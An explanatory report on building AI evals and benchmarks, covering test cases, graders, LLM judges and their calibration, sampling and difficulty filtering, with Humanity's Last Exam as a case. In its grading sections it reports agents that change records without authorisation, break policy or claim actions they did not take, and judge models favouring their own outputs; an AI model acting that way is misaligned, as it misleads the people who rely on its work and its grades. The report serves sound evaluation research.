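# How AI evals are built into benchmarks, and why people write their own

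## What an eval, a suite and a benchmark are

An eval, short for evaluation, is a test for an AI system. Someone gives the system an input, lets it run, and applies a rule to decide whether the result counts as a success. Software teams write evals to learn whether a change has broken their product, AI companies run them on models in development, and government institutes use them to find out what new models can do. Most readers see evals only as benchmark scores. Announcements of new language models often include a table of these scores, according to tidyverse, the group behind vitals, a package for writing evals in the R programming language. Each score summarizes many individual tests, sometimes a few dozen and sometimes many thousands.

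### One question and one flight

The smallest unit is the test case, which is one input together with its criteria for success. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the open-source eval software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a very simple one. The input is "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with only the answer", and the target is "Canberra". A trial is one attempt by a model at a test case, which here is a single reply. A model's output can vary from one run to the next, so evaluators often run several trials of the same test case. The grader decides whether a trial succeeded. It can be code, a person or another language model. In this example, a line of code that compares the reply with the target is enough.

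An agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, is harder to test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), separates the transcript, which is the full record of a trial, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. For an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that read only that message would pass the agent even if it had booked nothing.

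A test case of this sort needs a database, tools, rules and a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides all four for an invented airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the records, and a policy document to follow. A second language model plays the customer, working from an instruction the agent never sees. In one case the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

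When the conversation ends, code runs two checks. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database matches the single end state that the instruction and the policy allow, and 0 if it does not. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed. The grade is the product, r = r_action × r_output, so failing either check fails the trial. The wording of the conversation does not otherwise affect the grade.

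Even this grader can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by changing the records without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

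### From test cases to benchmarks

An eval is one or more inputs together with a rule for grading what the system does. The Canberra question with its grader is an eval, though a weak one. An evaluation harness is the software that gives the test cases to a model, records the trials, grades them and adds up the results. Inspect is one example.

A suite is a collection of test cases or evals run together for one purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support suite that tests refunds, cancellations and escalations. A benchmark is a suite with a name, fixed contents and a set scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The Canberra question would be part of a benchmark if somebody put it among a thousand other geography questions, froze the list, decided how to score it and published it under a name. τ-bench is also a benchmark, with 50 test cases for the airline and 115 for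 an online shop. An index is a single number computed from the scores on several benchmarks.

How to read a suite's score depends on what the suite is for. Anthropic distinguishes capability evals from regression evals. A capability suite tests what an agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate, because a team learns little from tests that its agent already passes. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do everything it used to do, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. A score of 90% is therefore good on a capability suite but worrying on a regression suite. Teams can also move test cases from one suite to the other. For example, once an airline's agent books simple return flights nearly every time, the team can move those cases into the regression suite and run them after every change. Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, runs a separate suite for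 each purpose.

### The same words for different things

Nobody has standardised these terms. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, uses "evals" for entire benchmarks with thousands of questions, while a product team may call a single test case an eval. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks. It adds in a footnote that others often call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

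"Task" is the most confusing term. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* explains how to run tests written for Harbor, a framework for testing agents, inside Inspect. It equates a Harbor task with an Inspect sample, and an Inspect task with a Harbor dataset. Researchers also use "task" to mean a kind of work. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark MMLU, counts 57 tasks, each a subject such as law or elementary mathematics with at least a hundred test questions.

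| Source | Word for one test case | Word for the set it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | task | evaluation suite |
| UK AISI (Inspect) | sample | task |
| Meridian Labs (Harbor) | task | dataset |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | test item | evaluation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | question | task |

From here on, "test case" means a single input with its success criteria, even where a source calls it something else, and "eval" and "benchmark" have the meanings given above. "Task" means a kind of work, as in the 57 tasks of MMLU. Some writers use "harness" for the software that runs the tests, and others use it for the software that turns a model into an agent, which this report calls the scaffold.

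### What a score belongs to

In the Inspect tutorial's Canberra question, a model that replies NEED_HINT is told that the answer is neither Sydney nor Melbourne and starts with C, and then gets a second try. A pass with the hint is weaker evidence of geographical knowledge than a pass without it, yet both would appear as 100%. The result also depends on the grader. The reply "The capital is Canberra" fails if the grader requires exactly "Canberra", but passes if the grader accepts any reply containing the word.

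Published scores depend on such choices more than readers may expect. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when Hendrycks and colleagues put a few solved examples from the same subject into the prompt, and about 37.7% without them. Scores also depend on settings such as how much randomness the evaluator allows in the output, how much reasoning effort the model may use, and which company's servers run it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to record the provider along with the model version, the prompt templates, the settings, the scoring configuration and the exact version of the code.

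Evals of agents usually also involve a scaffold, which assembles the prompt, passes the model's tool calls to the tools, shortens the history when it grows too long and determines when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The paper contrasts gaps of this kind with the 2 to 4 points that researchers commonly report as a meaningful advance in models.

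It is less clear how much this upsets comparisons between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with three models and the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, on 15 of its shop test cases. Switching the scaffold changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 cases. But each model had only one trial per case, and chance alone could account for a difference of about two cases, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the effect.

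Larger comparisons give mixed results on whether changing the scaffold changes how models rank. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarises a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which a change of scaffold made exact scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, and the result varies widely by benchmark. It is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the rankings largely agree, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where the scaffold can substantially affect which models look best. The second estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577), though its whole interval lies below that of the first. It seems safest to treat a percentage score as belonging to the model and scaffold together, and to trust a ranking of models only where somebody has checked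 it under more than one scaffold.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the scaffold next to the model in every row. In its 2025 results for τ-bench airline, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% with a scaffold named HAL Generalist Agent. The small model o4-mini scored 22% at low reasoning effort and 18% at high, a difference of two test cases out of 50.

Somebody who wants to buy or ship a particular booking agent should test the scaffold and the model together, since customers will get both. But it is a mistake to treat the result as a fact about the model alone.

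### How tests came to be bundled

Researchers had tested language systems on single datasets for years before large bundles became the norm. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), an influential early bundle, combined nine tasks in understanding English, all from existing datasets, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two questions mean the same. The test answers for four of the datasets were private. Researchers ran their systems on the test inputs and uploaded the results to a website, which showed a score for each task and ranked the systems by the plain average of those scores. A task with 146 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to therefore counted as much as one with 391,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

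GLUE gave researchers a single score to compete on, but Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the top models passed the human level within a year, and did so about as quickly on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. They responded with MMLU, which uses exam questions instead of linguistic exercises. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, and 14,079 of these form the test set. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts, partly an educated guess, was 89.8%. An MMLU test case is structured much like the Canberra question, with one input, one right answer, and a grader that only has to compare letters.

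BIG-bench, published in 2022, differed mainly in that anybody could submit a task. Reviewers judged each submission on ten criteria, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). The organisers wanted a "living benchmark" that would keep growing, rather than one that researchers would beat and discard. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on subjects from biology to film recommendations. The best models at the time averaged below 20 on a scale where human experts would come close to 100.

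Wei, who counts BIG-bench among his favourites, thinks it never gained much traction because it was a pain to run, with too many parts, some of them very long, and two different kinds of technical set-up. Researchers mostly used a subset of 23 hard tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. That subset then went through the cycle that the organisers had hoped to avoid. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, say that the latest models scored above 90% on it and that it had disappeared from reports on new models. They replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones, and revised each new task until two reference models both scored below 70% on it.

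OpenAI made an open call for tests outside academic publishing when it launched its model GPT-4 in March 2023. It released Evals, a free software framework for writing and running tests, and invited everyone to submit their most interesting examples. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4* announcement that it hoped Evals would become a way to "share and crowdsource benchmarks". The sample contribution was much smaller than MMLU, with ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong. OpenAI wrote that it used Evals to find shortcomings and prevent regressions, and that users could do the same for their own products. The payments company Stripe was already using it, alongside human evaluations, to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool built on GPT.

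OpenAI later sold a hosted product called Evals, separate from the public repository, with a dashboard for managing tests. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding this product down and recommended that customers rebuild their tests in Promptfoo, an open-source tool that lets a team keep its evals in a file next to its code.

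## Writing one test case and its grader

A test case should start from one behaviour that someone cares about. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) advise developers to pick a recent mistake, such as an agent forgetting to run the tests before calling a job finished, and to check for the one action the agent missed. "Refunds an order only after confirming who is asking" is specific enough to test because an agent either does it or doesn't, whereas "handles refunds well" is too broad.

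The next part of the test case is the input, for which a support team can use its own tickets. If they contain spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, tidyverse recommends leaving them in, since the finished product will have to handle both. It also advises against multiple-choice questions, although they are easy to grade, unless the product will offer users the same choices.

Stating what counts as success is harder than it looks. Anthropic proposes that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a user study in which nine practitioners wrote checks for a tool that picks out well-known names in tweets. All of them wanted a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # symbol. The study's software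 gave both of them the same code, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades.

People seem to agree more often when the question is narrow. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had two groups of people decide whether long outputs met specific yes-or-no criteria, and the groups agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. When Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked two annotators which of two answers was better, with ties allowed, they agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. The comparison is loose because the material and the annotators' training also differed.

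The instructions also have to mention everything the grader checks. If the tests look for a script in a particular folder and the instructions don't name that folder, a capable agent can fail.

The last step before choosing a grader is to write a reference solution, a known output that passes every check. It proves that the test case is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Anthropic says that when a strong model fails every one of many trials, the test case is most likely broken. Running a few deliberately wrong solutions also makes sense, because a grader that passes everything would pass the reference too.

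### Code, a language model or a person

Anthropic recommends code wherever it will do the job, LLM judges where it won't, and people mainly to check the other two.

| | Code | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per trial | Low, at least one model call per trial | High: about 500 hours for the 2,458 verdicts in Peng and colleagues' study |
| Consistency | Same verdict every time, given the same output | Can vary between runs, and with the wording of the prompt | Varies between people, and in one person over time |
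| Typical error | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form | Accepts partial evidence, or demands something the criterion never asked for | Miscounts, tires, or shifts the standard |

The errors in the middle column come from Peng and colleagues, who read through leading models' mistakes. In one case, the criterion was whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to hand over a secret key, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because the refusal was correct, but the human label was a fail.

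In mid-2026, the best model judges were still about as reliable as one trained annotator, and far cheaper. Peng and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied criteria a judge recognises and the share of unsatisfied ones. On research reports, the top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, while human annotators, scored against the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5%. On transcripts of coding agents, the top judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%, and the annotators averaged 90.5%.

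How many criteria a judge should grade in one call depends on the material. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, with permission to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. Peng and colleagues found that with four or five criteria in one call, every judge they tested lost accuracy on the coding transcripts, often by ten points or more, while accuracy on research reports changed little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no clear difference on the RiceChem dataset, where grading the whole rubric together changed three judges' accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points. Length may explain why the results differ, since the coding transcripts averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments) and the research reports about 7,000. Separate calls seem worth the money for long transcripts and optional for short answers.

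Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helps, but it cannot fix an error that the judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues saw most of the gain within three to five votes.

Sources disagree somewhat on whether a verdict should be pass/fail or a score. tidyverse advises starting with pass or fail, and adding up several such verdicts if you need a number. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Its human graders were rating overall quality, for example of summaries, which varies by degree, while an agent either told the customer the right amount or did not.

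### Grading the outcome or the path

A grader can check an agent's result or the steps it took. Grading the result avoids failing an agent for using a valid approach that the test's designers did not anticipate. Anthropic found that agents regularly find such approaches, which makes it too brittle to require certain tool calls in a certain order, though that is many developers' first instinct.

A grader that checks only the outcome can pass an agent that reached it by unacceptable means. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-graded trials from τ-bench. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, reported facts and rules accurately, done what it claimed to have done, and respected and answered the customer. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the original successes failed. In the online shop, Mistral Large 3's success rate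 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order.

The judge in that study was GPT-5, also one of the three models under test. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected and confirmed about 94% of the rejections, but this check could not reveal violations that the judge had missed.

Some violations matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 trials that had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench. In eleven instances, the agent added up prices in its text when the rules required a calculator tool. That is risky, but it didn't harm a customer who got the right total. A grader that failed every such trial would be as brittle as one that requires a fixed order of steps.

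A reasonable compromise is to grade the outcome, and to check the agent's path only for actions that matter in themselves. Mullen and Gunderman similarly use strict checks where there is one obviously right move, such as searching the web for today's weather, and outcome checks for complex work. Ignoring the path entirely can hide real improvements. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a rule that agents must ask for confirmation cut unauthorised actions by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 points. A grader that checked only task completion would have missed the fall in unauthorised actions.

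### A refund, worked in full

Suppose a shop's agent may refund orders under $100 once the customer confirms their identity with the postcode on the account. Anthropic's guide sketches a similar case, but the details here are invented. The customer writes, "hi my kettle came smashed, order 4417, can i get my money back??" The kettle cost $64. A second language model plays the customer and gives a postcode if the agent asks. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the database.

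The matching case keeps the order and the message, and changes only the postcode.

| | Refund due | Refund must be refused |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode given | Matches the account | Does not match |
| Database check (code) | Exactly one new refund, for order 4417, of $64.00; no other order or payment record differs | No new refund; no order or payment record differs |
| Forbidden action (code) | Any refund call before a successful identity check | Any refund call |
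| Required message (LLM judge) | Tells the customer that the shop is refunding $64 | Tells the customer that the shop has not issued a refund, and what to do next |
| Reference solution | Check the postcode, refund $64, confirm | Check the postcode, decline, explain the next step |

The database check is not enough on its own, because looking up a postcode doesn't change the orders or payments. An agent that skipped the identity check would leave the same records as one that did everything properly. The second check therefore goes through the tool calls in the transcript and fails the trial if a refund call comes before the identity check. In the refusal case, it fails any refund call, even one that the payment system blocked, because the agent still tried to pay a stranger. Otherwise the agent can work in any way, and may read the policy or look up the order first.

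Tone needs a judge. "Was the tone appropriate?" would leave the judge to supply its own standard. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that grades with rubrics, requires each item to be clear, to test exactly one thing, to be measurable and not to depend on the others. For the kettle, the judge could answer yes, no or unknown to four questions:

- Does the agent acknowledge that the kettle arrived broken?
- Does it explain why it needs the postcode?
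- Does it say plainly what will happen next?
- Does it avoid blaming or accusing the customer?

The fourth question is a harder test in the refusal case, where the agent has a reason to be suspicious.

If the database check, the forbidden action, the message and the tone counted equally toward the grade, an agent that politely refunded $64 without checking anyone's identity would get 75%. All-or-nothing scoring suits the first three better, because failing any of them spoils the result. The grade is the product of those three scores, as in τ-bench, and tone is scored separately. The tone score may be of little use to the team, since all three models that Cao and colleagues tested had perfect scores on it.

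Partial credit is useful when an unfinished job still has some value, or when developers want to see progress. In Anthropic's example, an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never processes the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A team can record both a pass-or-fail result to decide whether to release the agent and the number of completed steps to find out where it fails. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that all-or-nothing grading treats trivial and serious violations alike.

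Neither case is much use alone, because an agent that refunds everybody will pass the database check in the first and an agent that refuses everybody will pass it in the second. Anthropic learned this while building web search for its chatbot. Testing only whether the model searched when it should could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

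The amount should be tested with a separate pair of cases, using a $140 order and a correct postcode. An order of exactly $100 is also worth testing. The shop's policy says "under $100", so the agent should refuse, but the sketch in Anthropic's guide allows refunds of up to and including $100. Two experts could easily disagree about that order if nobody had written the rule down.

Before any model runs, both reference solutions should pass. A script that refunds the kettle twice should fail the first case, and so should one that refunds it before checking the postcode. A script that does nothing should fail both cases, the second because the customer never gets an explanation.

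### Checking the judge against people

Programmers can test the database check like any other code. To test the judge, they need to compare its verdicts with human ones. Suppose people label 100 outputs on one criterion, 60 good and 40 bad, and the judge then grades the same outputs without seeing the labels.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 57 | 3 | 60 |
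| People say bad | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The judge and the people agree on (57 + 30) / 100 = 87% of the outputs, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. People pass 60% of the outputs and the judge passes 67%, so if both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 53.4% of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.87 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

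*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that both figures depend on the mix of good and bad outputs. If 90% of the outputs were good instead of 60%, agreement would rise to 93% and kappa would fall to about 0.64, even if the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stayed the same.

Collot and colleagues prefer measures that treat good and bad outputs separately. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 57/60 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 30/40 = 0.75. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, here 0.70. Differences measured by the judge are on average J times the real ones, so if a new version of the agent truly produces 10 percentage points more good outputs, the judge will on average show an improvement of 7 points.

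These numbers can be used to correct a pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 60% of a new batch. Its specificity is 0.75, so it would pass 25% of the outputs even if all of them were bad. Each percentage point of truly good outputs raises the pass rate by 0.70 points, so the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 50%. As a check, if 500 of 1,000 new outputs are good, the judge passes 475 of the good ones and 125 of the bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

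Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for LLM judges. The paper shows that an uncorrected judge scores weak systems too high and very strong ones too low. For this judge, the error changes direction when about 83% of outputs are good.

Lee and colleagues' formula gives the 50% estimate a 95% interval from about 38% to 60% with 100 labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of new outputs. The interval is wide mostly because specificity is estimated from only 40 bad outputs, so further labelling should concentrate on bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two.

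The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new batch as on the labelled one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when a team compares two models. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions, but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models' biology answers, the corrected scores could favour the wrong model with high confidence. Anyone comparing two systems should label outputs from both, and should distrust corrected scores when J is small.

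It helps to know how well people agree with each other before blaming the judge. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports agreement on the quality of final answers of 0.720 between the judge and the human consensus, and 0.567 between the two annotators. The judge's higher figure is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because the consensus was the average of the two annotators' scores, which is less noisy than either person's scores. But the annotators' disagreement suggests that the criterion was vague enough for them to read it differently.

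### Which outputs judges favour

A judge's errors also tend to favour certain outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol and a third of a place for Qwen 3.8 27B. Answer quality cannot explain the gap, because the models were all ranking the same answers.

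Hiding the names does not remove the bias, which fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed them. Longer answers also ranked better, by 1.31 places for each doubling of length, though they may have been more complete. Physicians had not finished their review, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own answers but not which judges are right.

Judge models also prefer answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models (which anyone can download) in head-to-head comparisons where no judge graded its own answers. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Much of the effect correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge, so judges may favour familiar writing.

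Answer order was a bigger problem in the same experiment. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of the verdicts. The judges were fairly old models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so current ones may do better, but running each comparison in both orders is an easy precaution.

Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are yes-or-no. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that code can verify, so they knew the right verdict. On programming problems, most judges were more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, though its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so part of that ratio probably reflects how rarely it erred on other models' code. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve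 judges showed a clear bias. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Questions about communication were more prone to bias than questions about accuracy, so the tone rubric in the refund case needs care.

The bias is not universal. In Pombal and colleagues' medical test, Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. It found no family bias in Llama models, but Awuni and colleagues later measured a small one. A team therefore has to measure the bias of the judge it uses.

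A judge's consistent bias does limited harm when a team uses the same judge to test successive versions of one agent, because it affects every version in much the same way. The bias matters more when the team is choosing between models from different companies. In that case, a judge from a model family that isn't being compared is safer, and a panel of judges from several families reduces the bias further but doesn't eliminate it.

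### When the standard moves

Shankar and colleagues found that human labels often change during grading, although all these checks treat them as fixed. As their nine practitioners graded more outputs, five wanted to add criteria for kinds of failure they had not imagined, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had started with the rule that everything the tool extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

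The researchers named this criteria drift. It is partly unavoidable, because people need criteria to grade outputs but only find out what their criteria are by grading. Some of the changes came from learning what a good output looks like. The change to the proper noun rule is more worrying, because it moved the rule towards whatever the model happened to produce. Before accepting a change like that, a team should ask whether its users would accept it.

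Drift also spoils the calibration of a judge. If the standard changed after the fortieth output, the first 40 labels and the last 60 reflect different standards, and some of the judge's apparent errors will come from the graders' inconsistency. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. It is better to settle the criteria on a small batch, write them down, and then label the calibration set from the beginning. If the criteria change again, the old labels need to be rechecked. A participant who chose criteria before grading anything regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

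## Collecting test cases into a named benchmark

The shop in the refund example has a suite once it has a few dozen good test cases. To turn a suite into a benchmark, somebody has to decide what it should cover, where to get the cases, which to keep, what to publish, and what to compare results with. Each decision changes the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

### What to cover and where to find it

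Three benchmarks from 2025 test very different kinds of work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 hard academic questions with short answers. In Terminal-Bench (2025), an agent does jobs such as configuring a network or analysing data by typing commands into a computer's terminal. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets and other files that professionals deliver at work.

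A benchmark's coverage limits what a good score can mean. GDPval leaves out manual work, and also office work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. A manager who spends most of the day in meetings can't learn much about that part of the job from a GDPval score.

Exam questions are an easy source of test cases because they come with answers. The students who built MMLU took exam questions from free websites, so models may have been trained on them. Test cases drawn from real work are closer to what users want, but somebody has to remove private details and judge results that have no single right answer. Experts can write questions that exist nowhere else, but the benchmark then covers only the subjects they know. Reusing existing benchmarks, the source of all nine tasks in GLUE, saves labour but also copies their errors.

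Benchmark makers can also have a model write the test cases. Wei finds such evals finicky and considers them useful for quick experiments, but he wouldn't risk them in a benchmark meant to last.

### Four ways to sample

Suppose 80% of the shop's tickets are questions about where an order is, 15% are refund requests and 5% involve suspected fraud. The agent correctly handles 95% of the order questions, 80% of the refund requests and 40% of the suspected fraud cases. The shop wants 300 tickets for its benchmark.

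| Sampling | How the shop picks the tickets | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every ticket has the same chance | 90% |
| Stratified | 100 tickets of each kind | 72% |
| Targeted | Only suspected fraud | 40% |
| Convenience | Whatever is to hand, here a folder that the refunds team had already saved | 80% |

Only the random sample's plain average estimates how often the agent succeeds in daily use. But that sample would contain only about 15 fraud tickets, too few to show much about how the agent handles fraud. The stratified sample has 100, and if the shop knows the real share of each ticket type, it can still estimate the overall success rate by weighting the three results by those shares: 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 90%. With a convenience sample, the shop doesn't know what population of tickets the score represents.

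Nobody has a list of all academic questions, so Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) could not sample from one at random. It selected questions from contributors' submissions, with extra emphasis on mathematics. This mix affects which model scores higher. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 by 13.4% to 8.5% overall and by 18.6% to 9.1% in mathematics. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.4% in the humanities to o3-mini's 5.2%, so it would have ranked higher on a version with only humanities questions.

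The next section turns to a review of 445 benchmarks that asked how well such collections represent the abilities they are supposed to measure.

### Filtering for difficulty

Test cases that every model solves can't show which model is better, so makers often remove the easy ones. The way they choose which to remove can bias the comparison. Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 questions, and which ones A solves is unrelated to which ones B solves. If the makers drop every question that A solved, A scores 0% on the remaining 500 and B scores about 50%, although the two models were equally good. If B had failed on the same questions as A, it would also score 0%. Real models fall between these two cases because they share many weaknesses but not all of them.

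A milder rule drops only the cases that every model in a group solves every time. Each of those models loses the same number of passes, so their order stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a hard subset of CritPt v2, a benchmark of science problems, that leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset.

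Filtering out questions that models already solve also raises the share of questions with errors in the answer key. Say 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the other 980. The filter keeps the 196 sound questions that models fail, along with all 20 faulty ones, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 9%.

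Whatever the rule, a filtered benchmark no longer estimates how often a model succeeds on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) selects for easy prompts instead of hard ones. It has 544 tasks that people find easy and on which a failure should be surprising, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while the best score on HLE that year was about 55%. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and closely related versions.

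### What to publish and what to compare with

Publishing the test cases lets other people run them and find mistakes, but the answers can then end up in training data. Many makers therefore hold some cases back. The published part should resemble the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 test cases, five for each occupation, and Kelly and colleagues released a stratified subset of about 20%.

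Readers also need baselines to interpret a score. MMLU came with figures for random guessing, untrained people and experts. For HLE, readers can calculate the random-guessing baseline themselves. About 24% of its questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing would get up to 4.8% of the whole benchmark right. Four of the eight models in the launch results scored less than that. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

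Humanity's Last Exam reports a gap between models and human experts, but its table of scores lists only models. A human row would be hard to add, since nobody is an expert in all of its hundred-plus subjects. GDPval has a human baseline because every test case includes a professional's own work.

### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question was included. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports.

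The submission system first tested each contributor's question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

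Human reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions from 0 to 5 and helped contributors improve them. Each question got one to three reviews. In a second round, organisers and the best reviewers picked the questions to include. The reviewers checked difficulty and wording more than whether the answers were correct. A review took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers were instructed not to verify a solution if that would take longer than five.

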